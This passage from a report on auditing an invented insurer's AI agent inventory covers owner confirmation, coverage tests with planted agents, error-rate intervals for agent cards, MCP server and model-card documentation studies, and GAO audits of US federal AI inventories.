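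Of the 60 owners, 45 confirmed that the agent was theirs, 6 said it was not, and 9 never replied. The 9 should stay in the denominator, because an owner who ignores an auditor may also ignore an emergency. Leaving them out would raise the result from 75% to 88% (45 ÷ 51). In the stop drill, finding someone authorized to use the switch might take six of the seven minutes, a delay that testing the switch alone would not measure.

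Coverage depends heavily on where the auditor plants the agents:

| Where planted | Planted | Found in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Main low-code platform | 8 | 8 |
| Second low-code platform | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud account | 4 | 2 |
| Scripts on laptops | 4 | 1 |

If 85% of the insurer's real agents were on the main platform and 5% in each of the other places, the same results would imply coverage of about 93% instead of 70%. But the insurer knows the mix only for agents it has found, so the 93% figure is probably too high. The breakdown by place is more useful than either total. Unlike an estimate from two overlapping lists, this test doesn't need independent lists, because the auditor knows how many agents were planted. However, the planted agents must be about as hard to find as real ones.

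### What 12 wrong cards in 100 mean

Suppose the auditor draws 100 of the invented insurer's 720 cards at random and 12 have a material error, such as a missing connection. The best estimate is that 12% of all the cards are wrong, but a different 100 would probably give a different number. One standard method keeps every true share *p* for which a result of 12% would be unsurprising:

|0.12 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 100)

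The square root is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true share, and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 times that distance. The condition holds for values of *p* from about 7% to 20%. A sample of 100 cards would usually contain 2 to 12 wrong ones if 7% of all cards were wrong, and 12 to 28 if 20% were, so a result of 12 is just compatible with both.

The insurer therefore probably has between 50 and 140 wrong cards. It should decide before the audit what error rate counts as failure. If its limit is 5%, finding 12 wrong cards is a clear failure, because even the low end of the range is above the limit. Finding six would be inconclusive, because the range would run from about 3% to 12%.

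The calculation works only for a random sample. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 entries at random from part of a public list of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and tried to start each one once. Only 195, or 48.8%, worked. In the same test of 24 hand-picked servers, 66.7% worked. Chance could explain some of the gap because the second group was so small, but people who choose examples by hand tend to choose ones that work. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a larger census in which 4,838 servers returned tools and 4,318 failed to connect. The insurer's inventory may also contain agents that no longer run, and the auditor should count those as errors.

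The more fields a card has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an automated checker to compare the descriptions of 19,200 MCP tools with their code. It found a mismatch in about 10% of the tools, but 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one such tool. According to one description, a user would have to approve each order to an exchange, but the code submitted orders directly. The insurer's full card has 16 fields. If each field is wrong 2% of the time, independently, about 28% of cards contain at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁶). An auditor could therefore report the same cards as 98% accurate by counting correct fields, or 72% accurate by counting cards with no errors.

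Errors also cluster. In the study by Shi and colleagues, 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches. It makes sense for an auditor who finds a wrong card to check the same builder's other cards, but those results should stay out of the random sample because they would inflate the error rate.

Rechecking only the servers whose descriptions changed most in the past would miss too many later changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a public MCP registry for 89 days and found that rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most would have caught only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed later. Many other changes were in new servers, which had no history to rank.

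### How a measure can improve while risk does not

Suppose the invented insurer has 3,000 agents, 2,400 of them in the inventory. The inventory contains 120 of the 150 agents that belong in the high-risk tier. Management then rewards departments for registering agents, and staff add 300 existing meeting summarisers to the inventory. The share of agents recorded rises from 80% to 90%, but 30 high-risk agents are still missing.

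Reporting each measure by tier helps, but nobody knows the tiers of agents missing from the inventory. To get around this, the auditor can make some of the planted agents look risky, for example by having them read a dummy medical file, and report separately how many of those the team finds.

The other measures can mislead in similar ways. Card accuracy rises if owners delete statements that are hard to keep correct. One manager could "own" 500 agents and confirm them all, so the auditor should also report how many agents each owner has. The measured time to stop an agent falls if somebody warns the team about the drill.

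FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a real inventory with this problem. In July, the US Department of Homeland Security filled in most of the missing safeguard information for its high-impact AI uses. But its border agency moved an identity-checking tool to a lower category without giving a reason, and deleted the tool's safeguard entries. Its immigration agency did the same with the entries for a licence-plate reader, which it moved back to pilot status even though the tool had been in operation since September 2025. A score that counts only required fields would not fall after such changes, because the deleted fields are no longer required.

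Some reclassifications may be correct, and the department explained one of them. An auditor should therefore list every agent that has moved to a lower tier since the last audit and ask why each one was moved.

### Audits of US government inventories

US federal agencies have to keep inventories of their AI uses, and auditors have repeatedly found gaps in them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked the first inventories. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five gave complete information for every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Two inventories included entries that the agencies later decided were not AI.

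GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most detailed audit, and it covers the tax agency, the IRS. The IRS inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% had no record of whether the tool was active or what stage it had reached. GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one entry. The IRS had listed a code translator and a chatbot together because programmers used both in the same work, while GAO wanted them listed separately because they ran independently.

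The inventory also left out several tools used in criminal investigations and AI that a contractor used to verify taxpayers' identities. The officials responsible knew about the inventory but did not realise that it covered contracted tools. The IRS clarified its policy in February 2026.

IRS staff knowingly accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit because they preferred a partial entry to none. This is defensible if somebody completes the entries later, but the IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts, so the entries could easily stay incomplete.

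Other agencies had similar trouble. Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had initially omitted 66 AI uses, including a facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. The agency kept an internal list in 2024 but said it didn't publish it because of staff turnover and a lack of documentation, according to ExecutiveGov.

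GAO found tools missing from the IRS's inventory through interviews, documents and its related audits, but this gives no estimate of how many were missing. Planted agents would provide that estimate.

### How completely people fill in model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on the sharing site Hugging Face as of October 2022. About 43% had a model card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% covered limitations and 15.4% covered evaluation. Environmental impact appeared in 2.0%, and model-building software had apparently written about 85% of those sections.

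More recent studies show a similar pattern. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% described the model's architecture, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* used a program to generate records for 97,940 Hugging Face models. The records contained all the required fields but, on average, only 19.5% of the model-card fields. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

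Some of those gaps may be errors by the program. It recorded no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, but *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), a close reading of 378 cards, found that more than half had a section on intended use. If the insurer's auditor uses software to score agent cards, someone should read a few dozen of them to check its scores.

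### What carries over to agents

The insurer should expect the same kinds of gap. People tend to complete the fields that are easy or automatic and skip those that require judgement, as vendors did in the AI Agent Index. The auditor should therefore score the purpose, limitations and risk assessment separately from the fields the platform fills in. The IRS's experience also suggests that registration rules should explicitly mention agents bought from vendors.

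The percentages are much less transferable. An employer can refuse to let an undocumented agent go live, whereas nobody can order most publishers on Hugging Face to complete a card. Federal inventories list uses of AI, so one entry can cover several tools. A low-code agent can change the same day its owner confirms its card. The insurer's cards will therefore probably be more complete than public model cards but go out of date faster.

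### Whether better records reduce incidents

None of these audits and studies measured whether inventories, cards or traces lead to fewer incidents. The closest is an experiment in which Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% for the second batch of 16 models, but the cards had no clear effect on the first batch of 26. This suggests that a card may attract users, but higher downloads aren't evidence that a model is safe.

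The IRS audit does suggest a financial benefit. GAO found at least six AI uses across five business units that extracted data from paper tax forms. In another case, two units built similar tools for analysing the same form, and officials said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other tool sooner.

One company would find it difficult to test directly whether good cards reduce harm. Suppose 2% of agents cause a harmful incident each year and good cards would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 2,300 agents with cards and 2,300 without, nearly twice as many as the invented insurer knows about. Better records also make incidents easier to notice, so the number recorded could rise even if harm fell.

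In a smaller trial, the auditor could describe an invented fault to 40 employees, give half of them the agent's card, and time how long each takes to identify the agent's owner and the systems it could have damaged. This would show whether cards speed up the response to an incident, but not whether they prevent one.
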